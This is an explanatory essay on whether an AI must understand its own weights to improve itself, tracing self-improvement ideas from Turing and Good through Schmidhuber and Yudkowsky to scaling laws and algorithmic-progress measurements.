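# Whether an AI Must Understand Its Own Weights to Improve Itself

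## Two ways to make an AI better, and what understanding its weights means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make AI systems more capable, and the more capable systems then help with the next round. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced AI models can do, found that some writers use the term whenever models' abilities feed back into improving models, while others use it only when that feedback is strong.

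Definitions of recursive self-improvement also differ on whether the system has to understand itself. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares definitions from 1965 to 2026. Two from 2007 include self-understanding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wrote of an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote of a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself. More recent definitions tend to leave this out. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, requires only that an AI system design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and notes that no system does so yet. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026)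 similarly finds that although several laboratories report that AI generates most of their new code, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

The older and newer definitions can cover different cases because current AI systems are neural networks, and a developer can build one, and then a better one, without knowing how either works inside.

### Weights, training and edits

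A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions, called weights. *Understanding understanding* (2020) writes the function as y = N(x, W), where x is the input, y is the output and W is the weights. In a language model, x is text and y is a set of probabilities for what comes next. Computing y from x is called a forward pass, and it does not change W.

Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, points out that a network's weights and architecture together fully specify what it does on every possible input. The architecture is the fixed layout that determines which numbers multiply which. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but the printout doesn't show what the numbers are for. Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2025), in *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields*, write that weights have traditionally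 been viewed as "opaque byproducts of optimization".

The optimization in question is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by w₁ and then multiply the result by w₂. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 3, an input of 2 gives an output of 6. In the only training example, the right output for 2 is 10. The error is the square of the gap, (6 − 10)² = 16.

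The next step is to find the slope of the error for each weight, meaning how fast the error changes as that weight rises. A small nudge to the weight gives an estimate. Raising w₁ from 1 to 1.001 moves the output to 6.006 and the error to about 15.952, a fall of 0.048 for a rise of 0.001, so the slope is about −48. The same nudge to w₂ gives a slope of about −16. (Calculus gives exactly these values: 2 × (6 − 10) × w₂ × 2 for w₁, and 2 × (6 − 10) × w₁ × 2 for w₂.) The procedure then multiplies each slope by a small number that the developer picks, here 0.01, and subtracts the result from the weight.

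| | Before the step | Slope of the error | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | −48 | 1.48 |
| w₂ | 3 | −16 | 3.16 |
| Output for an input of 2 | 6 | | 9.35 |
| Error | 16 | | 0.42 |

One step removes most of the error, and it doesn't require knowing what w₁ or w₂ is for. Neither weight has much meaning on its own, because any two weights whose product is 5 fit the example perfectly, such as 1 and 5 or 2 and 2.5. If the weights had started at 3 and 1 instead of 1 and 3, the same step would have taken them to 3.16 and 1.48, which is the same function with the two numbers swapped. *Understanding understanding* reports that real networks also end up with different weights when the starting point or the order of examples changes, and that single weights seem to mean nothing except in combination. Real training repeats the step over vast numbers of examples, and an algorithm called backpropagation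 finds all the slopes in one sweep, which avoids nudging the weights one at a time. Each step takes far more computation at that scale, but it still needs only the slopes.

Everything the developer chose in this example is part of the training recipe: the architecture (two multiplications in a row), the data (one example), the objective (the squared gap), the optimizer (plain gradient descent), the settings (0.01) and the compute (one step). Fine-tuning is further training that starts from already trained weights, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset.

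Developers often fine-tune a model with a low-rank edit. Most of a network's weights sit in large tables, or matrices, and a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million weights. A rank-one edit multiplies one column of 1,000 numbers by one row of 1,000 numbers, so 2,000 numbers determine a change to each of the million weights. A low-rank edit is the sum of a few rank-one edits. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual trained form, gradient descent picks the numbers.

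An editor can also choose them without any training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) supplies a tool that replaces a matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, where u is a direction, written as a list of numbers, and α is a fraction. This reduces the part of W's output that lies along u by the fraction α. Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), u is (1, 0) and α is one half. The first row shrinks to (1, 0.5) and the second stays the same, so the input (1, 1) now gives (1.5, 3) instead of (3, 3). The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know which direction to weaken in a network with billions of weights.

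### The editing route and the successor route

On the editing route, a person or an AI system decides how to change a network's existing weights and makes those changes directly, without training. On the successor route, an AI system helps train a better model, for instance by choosing data, writing training code or running experiments, and gradient descent sets the weights.

With the two-weight network, someone on the editing route would see that the output is 6 and should be 10, notice that the output is the input times both weights, and set w₂ to 5. That takes some knowledge of how the weights combine. Someone on the successor route would run more training steps, add examples, or try a learning rate of 0.005 instead of 0.01, and keep whatever gave the smallest error. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a language model had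 improved smaller networks by editing their weights, and Fan and colleagues reported one that edited its own weights.

Other writers make similar distinctions. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, wants to reserve the term for an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. He calls what the laboratories plan AI-automated research, and he expects it to consist mostly of curating data, tuning parameters and improving training environments, much as human researchers do now. A forum discussion, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, separates an "easy" form, in which AI researchers replace human ones, from a "hard" form, in which the AI has to change its own architecture and somehow keep its memories and goals. The easy form matches the successor route well, but the hard form demands more than the editing route, because changing only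 the values of the AI's weights would not qualify.

Much current work lies between the two routes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and places 340 of them in a category where a model generates data, rewards or teaching signals that then update its own weights. In a typical loop, the model writes solutions to mathematics problems, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the developers' code fine-tunes the model on the rest. The model influences its own future weights without inspecting them. Because gradient descent still sets the values, this work belongs with the successor route, as does test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it is in use, for one query or one session.

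Evolutionary methods are harder to classify. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite GENOME, a system that applies evolutionary operators directly to LoRA weights. Such methods vary and recombine the weights and keep the versions that score well. They count as editing by definition because they use no gradients, but they require no more understanding than gradient descent does. The same doubt applies to any edit that a language model proposes and then tests. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a benchmark score may have come from search rather than understanding. A random-search control, in which random edits go through the same selection as the reasoned ones, can help distinguish the two.

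Agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or surrounding code fall outside both routes, because they leave the weights alone.

### Four meanings of "understanding"

People who argue about whether anyone understands neural networks often mean different kinds of knowledge by "understanding," and these matter differently to the two ways of improving an AI.

The most modest kind of understanding is knowing the recipe for producing a network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) observes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can learn to understand those lines, but everyone's understanding of the trained network remains much shallower. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses a proposal to describe networks in this way, by architecture, objective and learning algorithm,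 on the grounds that the particular computations emerge from these. The paper notes, however, that the dataset also shapes the result and is far from compact.

A second kind is the ability to predict behaviour. A developer who has tested a model on a thousand problems can forecast how it will do on a thousand similar ones. Weights can also be used for prediction. Atkinson describes networks that take another network's weights as input and estimate its test performance or training settings. Such an estimate may be accurate even if nobody can explain why. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) accordingly treats a network's behaviour, the factors that generated the network and its weights as separate sources of insight. Predictions from tests are least reliable for inputs unlike the tested ones, and deliberately misleading inputs fool even the best image classifiers far more easily than they fool people.

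Understanding can also mean locating the part that causes a behaviour. Checking a location involves changing the suspected weights, or the activity they produce, and seeing whether the behaviour changes while the rest stays intact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) raises the problem that an explanation can satisfy a human observer without reflecting the mechanism inside, and this kind of intervention guards against that. But locating the part doesn't fully explain the behaviour. In the two-weight network, setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, so the intervention would flag both weights without showing how they combine.

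The most demanding kind of understanding is an explanation of the whole computation. For the two-weight network after its step, "multiply the input by about 4.68" is a complete explanation. It replaces two weights with one number and holds for every input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes judging explanations of real networks similarly, by how much they compress and whether the understanding they give generalises. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the features, circuits and algorithms inside trained networks, believe that such explanations exist. But according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field does not yet share a formal definition of such an explanation, which makes it hard to say when one would be complete. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* suggests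 a practical standard, which is having a language in which people could write code that constructs a network able to play Go without any learning.

Someone can start building a successor with a training recipe and a test score. To edit a model's weights directly without relying on search, they need to know at least which weights to change and roughly in which direction.

### What the evidence would have to show

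Whether an AI must understand its own weights to improve itself is really a question about three claims, and the answers need not agree.

The boldest claim is that understanding is necessary. Zhang and colleagues formalize it as the Introspection Threshold Conjecture. They use a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, under which a program can obtain and use a complete description of itself, to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, scores the result and rewrites the code in response. The rewritten program can then do the same. They conjecture that, within their formal model, only a system that starts from this architecture can sustain recursive self-modification. They do not claim that such a system would get better at anything in practice, since that depends on how it scores itself and what changes it can make.

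How much interpretability the conjecture requires depends on what counts as the "self". If it is a bare language model, Zhang and colleagues want the description to extend to its weights, though not to copy every one. If it is a whole laboratory pipeline, including the training code, a readable recipe might supply much of the description, and the conjecture would require far less interpretability than it first appears to. Fan and colleagues instead call a model's rewriting of its own weights "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement". That claim is about editing weights, and it could hold whether or not the model understands what it edits. A line of successors would count against both claims if each were better than the last, and better at producing the next, while nobody read or edited a weight. One improved successor would not be enough, because both claims concern improvement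 that continues.

The successor route may also work without an understanding of the weights, but more slowly. Lermen's example is an AI agent that can tell a model's working memory is too small but does not know how to enlarge it. The agent has to guess at a change to the recipe, train, measure the result and guess again. Supporting this view would require evidence that not understanding the weights adds delay beyond what computing power, data and testing already cause. Chen and colleagues offer a rival explanation for slow progress. Across the work they surveyed, self-improvement was about as strong as the signal used to judge it. Formal proof checkers gave the strongest signals, and a model's unaided evaluation of itself gave the weakest. A laboratory with a poor signal would progress slowly even if it understood every weight. Developers might also choose to hold back a successor because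 they cannot tell what it will do.

The last claim is that if weights became readable, they would open a faster route to improvement than training. Lermen thinks that direct self-modification, by a system that is transparent to itself and gets quick feedback, would very likely lead to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden and steep rise in capability. Trying an edit can take little computing power, and the sessions that Fan and colleagues describe run only forward passes. But for editing to be the faster route, it would have to improve the system more than training does with the same computing power, and the gains would have to carry over to held-out problems, which played no part in making or choosing the edit. The gains would also have to continue after the obvious faults are gone, since each fault can be fixed only once.

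## 1950 to 2011: self-improvement imagined as a program that rewrites itself

People proposed self-improving machines decades before large neural networks existed, and the earliest proposals did not require a machine to understand itself. Most of the writers who later added that requirement pictured AI as a program with readable source code.

### Machines that learn and machines that design

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made one of the first proposals. He estimated that sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write by hand a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a much simpler "child machine" and educating it. An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, then try another design. Turing compared this to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary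 material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. This is an early outline of the successor route, except that a person designs each machine.

In Turing's account, the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Understanding would make the process faster, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. But the cause might lie in the design of the child machine or in its lessons, so tracing it doesn't always require reading what the machine has learned.

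Turing also thought that a machine could help write its own programs, predict the effect of changes to its own structure, or observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs accordingly. A machine needs some model of its own workings to predict the effect of a change, but it can modify a program in response to results with only a record of what worked.

The statistician I. J. Good imagined machines doing the design work themselves. In a 1951 book review, quoted in a collection titled *recursive self-improvement*, he guessed that machines would pass human intelligence about when a machine "could do its own programming". He argued this more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity,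 so such a machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument requires the machine to be good at engineering, but not to inspect its own circuits, and its own design is only one thing it might work on.

Good thought that people needed to understand more about the brain, or about thought, to build the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network whose behaviour his theory of the brain would make "partly explicable". But he doubted that its designers would need a detailed knowledge of meaning, because the network would largely handle that if they chose its parameters correctly. He expected them to find the parameters by speculation, theory and experiment, and then teach the machine by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child. He also thought it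 fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

### A network with access to its own weights

In 1993 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out how a neural network could change its own weights. His paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* put the weight-changing procedure inside the network, whereas in ordinary training people write that procedure and it runs outside the network.

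Every connection in his network has a binary address. Ten digits are enough for 1,000 connections. One group of output units produces an address, and at the next time step a special input unit carries the current weight of the connection at that address. A second group of output units produces the address of a weight to change, and one more output unit produces the amount of the change. For example, the network might read a weight of 0.7 at address 613. If it then outputs the address 613 and the amount −0.2, the weight becomes 0.5. Other input units carry the network's recent errors. Since the connections that produce the addresses have addresses too, the network can in principle change the way it changes itself.

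Gradient descent is still used to find good starting weights. The network changes its own weights as it runs through a training sequence. The procedure then calculates how a small change in each starting weight would affect the total error, including through the network's changes to itself. This requires tracking how every starting weight has influenced every current weight, which takes one number for each pair of weights, or a trillion numbers for a network with a million weights. Schmidhuber also warned that training could easily get stuck in poor solutions. He presented the design as a thought experiment and did not train such a network. Almost thirty years later, Irie, Schlag and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, wrote in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022) that they knew of few if any practical studies of the idea.

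This network can access all of its weights, but it starts with no information about what they do. It has to learn how to use the weights it reads through gradient descent, and a change it makes to itself counts as useful only if it lowers the error. The network might learn to represent some of its own workings, or it might learn only a crude rule, such as shrinking certain weights after a mistake. The proposal doesn't depend on which one it learns, so it assumes very little self-understanding.

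### A program that proves its rewrites are improvements

Ten years later Schmidhuber proposed a machine with a far stricter standard. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with two pieces of software. One is an ordinary problem solver, which can be as poor as its designers like, and the other searches for proofs.
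2. The designers supply axioms, which are statements that the proofs may take for granted. These describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the starting program is, what the designers know about the environment, and how much reward each outcome brings. They also put a cost on computing time, including the time spent looking for proofs.
3. The proof searcher runs many small programs that propose a rewrite and try to build a proof about it. These programs can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so a false line cannot slip in unless an axiom is false.
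4. After adding lines, a program can check whether it has reached the "target theorem". This states that carrying out the rewrite now would bring a higher expected total of future reward than leaving the software as it is.
5. If so, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher along with everything else.

For example, suppose the problem solver takes 100 steps to sort a list, a proposed replacement always gives the same answer in 60, and installing the replacement takes 50 steps. If the axioms imply that at least two more lists will need sorting, the change saves at least 30 steps. The target theorem requires more than this saving, because the machine could keep its current software for now and find a better rewrite later. The proof must therefore also show that switching now is better than waiting. This requirement is why Schmidhuber could claim that any rewrite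 the machine accepts is the best available, relative to its axioms, and that the machine will not get stuck after a merely convenient first step.

The Gödel machine needs a great deal of a particular kind of self-knowledge. It holds an exact description of its own code and must deduce what a change to that code would do, which in the terms used for neural networks is prediction with certainty. It does not need an explanation of why its present methods work if it can prove that others will do better.

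An axiom can list a trained network's weights, since they are numbers in memory, but working out what follows from them is much harder. Turing called the common assumption that a mind which has a fact also has all its consequences a fallacy. For a network with billions of weights, the gap between having the weights and knowing their consequences is very wide. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of only 20 pieces, and running the model shows what it does on one of them. A proof about all of them would have to rely on some regularity in the weights that covers vast numbers of inputs at once, and researchers mostly lack explanations of this sort.

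Even a complete explanation of the weights would not finish the proof, because the target theorem is about reward. In the earlier network with two weights, it is easy to prove that weights with a product of 5 turn an input of 2 into the required 10, but that single training example doesn't establish whether an input of 3 should give 15. Developers train networks on examples largely because they can't define a task such as answering questions well formally enough for anyone to deduce the right answer to a new case. They could add an axiom that future problems will resemble the test problems, and the machine might then prove from test scores that an edit will probably help. But such a proof would rest on the axiom and the scores, and it could succeed without any explanation of what the weights do.

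Schmidhuber accepted that the Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. He didn't consider this a great loss, since people "cannot do much either" without a proof. Neural network training suggests that they can, because developers keep changes that do well on tests without proof that they will continue to do well. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later coding agent that rewrites its own code, also uses tests instead of proofs.

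### Rewriting source code, and why it was expected to be fast

Yudkowsky gave the self-rewriting program its best-known form in two blog posts of December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*. He thought the Gödel machine involved the right kind of recursion, but he considered the problem harder than Schmidhuber seemed to. His version didn't require proofs. He used "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms, which is narrower than the meaning that later became common.

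One of Yudkowsky's examples was an AI that sets out to write a better algorithm for storing, associating and retrieving memories. A commenter who was a professional programmer asked how the AI would know what counted as better, since a new algorithm might store memories well but retrieve them badly. Yudkowsky answered that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what the memory code did, which other tasks depended on it, and why. He conceded that an AI without this insight would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably dominate its development for the time being. His answer assumes that the AI knows the purpose of its parts, which is a substantial assumption, though a natural one if programmers wrote those parts for a purpose. The wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, similarly concludes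 that architectures not designed to rewrite themselves, including neural networks, would have a harder time improving themselves.

Self-improvement was expected to be fast because each gain would help produce the next. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared this feedback to reinvesting the income from a bond. A constant effort produces steady gains, y = mt, where y is the level reached, m is the rate and t is time. If the gains add to the effort, growth follows dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = eᵐᵗ. At 10 per cent interest a year, 100 dollars grows to 600 over fifty years if the owner saves the interest without reinvesting it, and to about 14,800 with continuous reinvestment.

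A commenter objected that this equation does not separate slow growth from fast, because m can take any value. At 1 per cent, the reinvested 100 dollars grows to only about 165. The objection is fair to the equation, but Yudkowsky further argued that an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements, whereas people had been improving technology with brains that stayed much the same. He thought such an AI would either stall or accelerate sharply, which he called going "FOOM". The summary on a later repost of *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the chance of anything resembling human-scale progress as "unbelievably low".

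A simple model illustrates the reasoning behind this claim. Suppose that each improvement makes possible another one r times its size. If r is 0.5, the gains add up to no more than twice the first. If r is 1.5, ten rounds add up to about 113 times the first. Steady progress requires r to stay close to 1, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should. Turing had used a similar picture for ideas, comparing most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, where each idea gives rise on average to less than one more. But r could fall if the easiest improvements come first, and some commenters expected slowdowns of this kind. One of them added that the AI would depend on human programmers and the human economy for its early progress, so it would at first improve on a human timescale.

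Self-optimizing compilers are an example of self-improvement that stalls. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a machine, and an optimizing compier makes those instructions run faster. It can compile itself and so become faster, but it still produces the same instructions as before, so compiling itself a second time gains nothing. A comment under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post in the same debate, argues more generally that feedback does not produce sustained improvement if the output is flat or bounded.

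Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a fast takeoff. He thought people were badly suited to programming, like painters with no visual cortex, whereas an AI might have something like a sense for code. He also thought computer hardware had advanced far beyond AI theory, so a correct design might already have plenty of computing power available. And he expected a sudden jump once an AI understood how to do AI theory as human researchers do. He wrote that this would require the AI to be able to rewrite a textbook on AI, not just its own source code.

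This last condition fits the successor route as well as the editing route, since an AI that could advance the theory of learning could train a better network without understanding the old one. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* saw this in 2008. The commenter expected an AI's code to be small and already well optimized, with the "mind" consisting mostly of learned coefficients and connections. Such a mind might be unable to reorganize itself, because its complexity could grow faster than its ability to understand itself. It could still build a better AI, the commenter wrote, but the "self" part of self-improvement might not work. Someone replied that building a better AI and improving itself were pretty much the same thing for an AI, apart from the extra difficulty of giving a newly written system the same goals.

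They can differ in speed, though. When another reader asked about a human who altered the genes that build the brain, Yudkowsky expected relatively slow returns, partly because a child takes eighteen years to grow up. He thought returns would be slow even without that wait, because nobody has much insight into how genes affect brains. His case for speed therefore depended on insight as well as feedback, and the feedback equation leaves out insight.

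### Whether the method can be extended

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reworked the argument without mentioning source code or self-understanding. He asked whether the method that produces the first human-level AI would be extendible, meaning that people or machines could easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If it is, the first AI will soon have a more intelligent successor, and that successor can extend the method again. To argue that this process would continue, Chalmers also assumed that gains in intelligence bring comparable gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

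He considered several methods. The first two columns of the table follow his discussion, and the third adds what each extension would require someone to understand.

| Method | How to extend it | Understanding required |
|---|---|---|
| Direct programming | Improve the program | What the parts of the program do |
| Machine learning | Improve the learning algorithm, or continue the learning | The training recipe and a way to measure results |
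| Artificial evolution | Improve the evolutionary algorithm, or continue the evolution | How to vary candidates and score them |
| Brain emulation | No obvious way, since better scanning gives only a more faithful copy | How the brain works, for any gain beyond extra speed |
| Biological reproduction | No obvious way | How genes shape intelligence |

Among extendible methods, only direct programming requires knowing how the finished system works. Someone can extend machine learning or artificial evolution without ever looking inside the resulting systems. Chalmers's argument therefore applies to a trained network that nobody can read, while Yudkowsky's picture of an AI revising its memory code does not. The argument doesn't establish how far each method can be extended. An algorithm that is easy to improve a little may be hard to improve a lot, yet still count as "extendible".

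In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that building software with human-level intelligence would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose forecasts they were criticizing, replied that they had overestimated how much there was to understand. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. That is far too little to specify each connection separately, so he concluded that the design must consist largely of repeated patterns. Kurzweil granted that a brain gains much more information from experience and learning, but pointed out that AI systems do too. In his view, a builder would need to understand the compact design and could leave the rest to learning.

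## 2012 to 2026: how capability grew while trained weights went unread

Kurzweil's division of labour, in which people understand a compact design and leave the rest to learning, is close to how neural networks have improved since 2012. That year AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks soon displaced most other approaches to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes progress since then to computing power, better algorithms and data.

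### Measuring a better recipe by the compute it saves

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer recipe needs to reach a fixed score. If an old recipe needs 100 units of computation to reach 80 per cent on a test and a new one needs 25, the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. The measurement requires only a test score and a count of arithmetic operations, so nobody has to look inside the network.

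Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to image recognition. They trained AlexNet and a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They multiplied the number of operations per image by the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. That network needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as much computation per pass.

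The result depends on the target. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the gain would have been 30-fold if its makers had stopped there. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes the more general point that an old network can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so the choice of target can make better algorithms look unimportant or appear to explain almost everything.

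Four years later, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made a similar estimate for text. They fitted an equation to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 instead of retraining the models. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of nearly 3× a year, which compounds to about 22,000× over the nine years from 2014. Ho and colleagues caution that they never directly observed a gain that large.

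### More compute, and rules for dividing it

The simplest way to improve a model is to use more computation with much the same method. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet GPT-3 could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers have achieved this by using more and better chips and training for longer.

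They had a reason to expect that the extra compute would help. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many small language models and found that their error fell along a smooth curve as the models, the data and the compute grew. An equation for such a curve is called a scaling law. The version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

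where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of word pieces in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results of training runs. The equation includes the number of weights but none of their values.

Hoffmann and colleagues used this approach to correct an expensive mistake in Kaplan's rule, under which a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They tested the new rule by training a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Putting the two models into their equation shows what had gone wrong.

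| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Word pieces of data (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size, A/Nᵅ | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited data, B/Dᵝ | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss that remains, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

A shortage of data added almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as a shortage of weights did. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights but scored 67.5 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent. Ho and colleagues calculate that the new rule reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time.

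Later researchers also worked out why Kaplan's rule was wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) summarize the reasons in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*: the experiments used models that were too small, the count of weights left out those representing individual word pieces, and the learning rate took the same time to warm up regardless of the size of the run. These were all mistakes in how training was run and measured, and the researchers could find them without interpreting any trained network.

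### Architecture and optimizers

Hernandez and Brown credit their 44-fold gain partly to residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2015. The team had noticed that very deep networks did worse than shallower ones even on their training examples, although a deep network can match a shallow one if its extra layers pass the signal on unchanged. Residual connections make that easy to learn. A block of layers that would compute F(x) from its input x instead outputs F(x) + x, so a block whose weights are all zero leaves the signal unchanged. A plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.5 per cent of test images, and the same network with residual connections misclassified 25 per cent.

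He and colleagues looked inside their networks to some extent. They checked that the slopes used in gradient descent were a healthy size, which made it unlikely that they were fading before they reached the early layers. They also measured how strongly each layer responded. But they left open why plain deep networks trained so badly, and their fix didn't depend on knowing what any layer had learned to detect.

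The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, reads a passage one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. In a transformer, each position can draw directly on the others through an operation called attention, which allows a whole training passage to be processed at once. The designers reasoned about this parallelism and about how many steps a signal must take between distant words, then compared variants by translation quality. The paper also shows some attention patterns that seem to follow sentence structure, but only to illustrate the finished model.

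Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2×, with a range of 3.3× to 45.7×. The range may be wide partly because the gain depends on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers side by side, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute common in 2017 gave about 77×. At very small scales, LSTMs can be more efficient, according to earlier findings cited in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

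Most other changes to the architecture have mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had saved less than a factor of 2 in compute. The separate gains, including the gain from replacing LSTMs, multiply to 21.7× at that scale, but the measured total was only 7.9×. One widely used component, SwiGLU, came from a 2020 paper in which Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, tried several formulas and kept those with the best scores. He attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence", and offered no explanation of why they worked.

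Better optimizers have also contributed less than a factor of 2 in these experiments. Adam, a popular optimizer from 2014, keeps a running average of each weight's recent slopes and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step size. A weight whose slope stays at 0.01 moves by a full step, while one whose slope alternates between 10 and −10 hardly moves because its average slope is near zero. Adam therefore responds to how consistent the slopes are, regardless of what the weight does in the network.

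### Better data, feedback and longer answers

Improvements in data are hard to separate from improvements in algorithms, and may be larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a model released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's training recipe would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. The move from raw web pages to filtered text, and to text written by other models, probably explains part of it.

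DistilBERT, from 2019, is an early example of one model learning from another. Its makers trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, BERT, and Epoch AI reports that it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. To give the small network a good start, its makers copied every second layer from BERT, which they could do without knowing what the weights encoded.

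Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of how much human feedback improved models. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the second network rated highly. The raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the training also made the models somewhat worse on some standard tests, so this preference doesn't mean that feedback was equivalent to a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI relied on answers and rankings, and the method works the same way whatever the weights contain.

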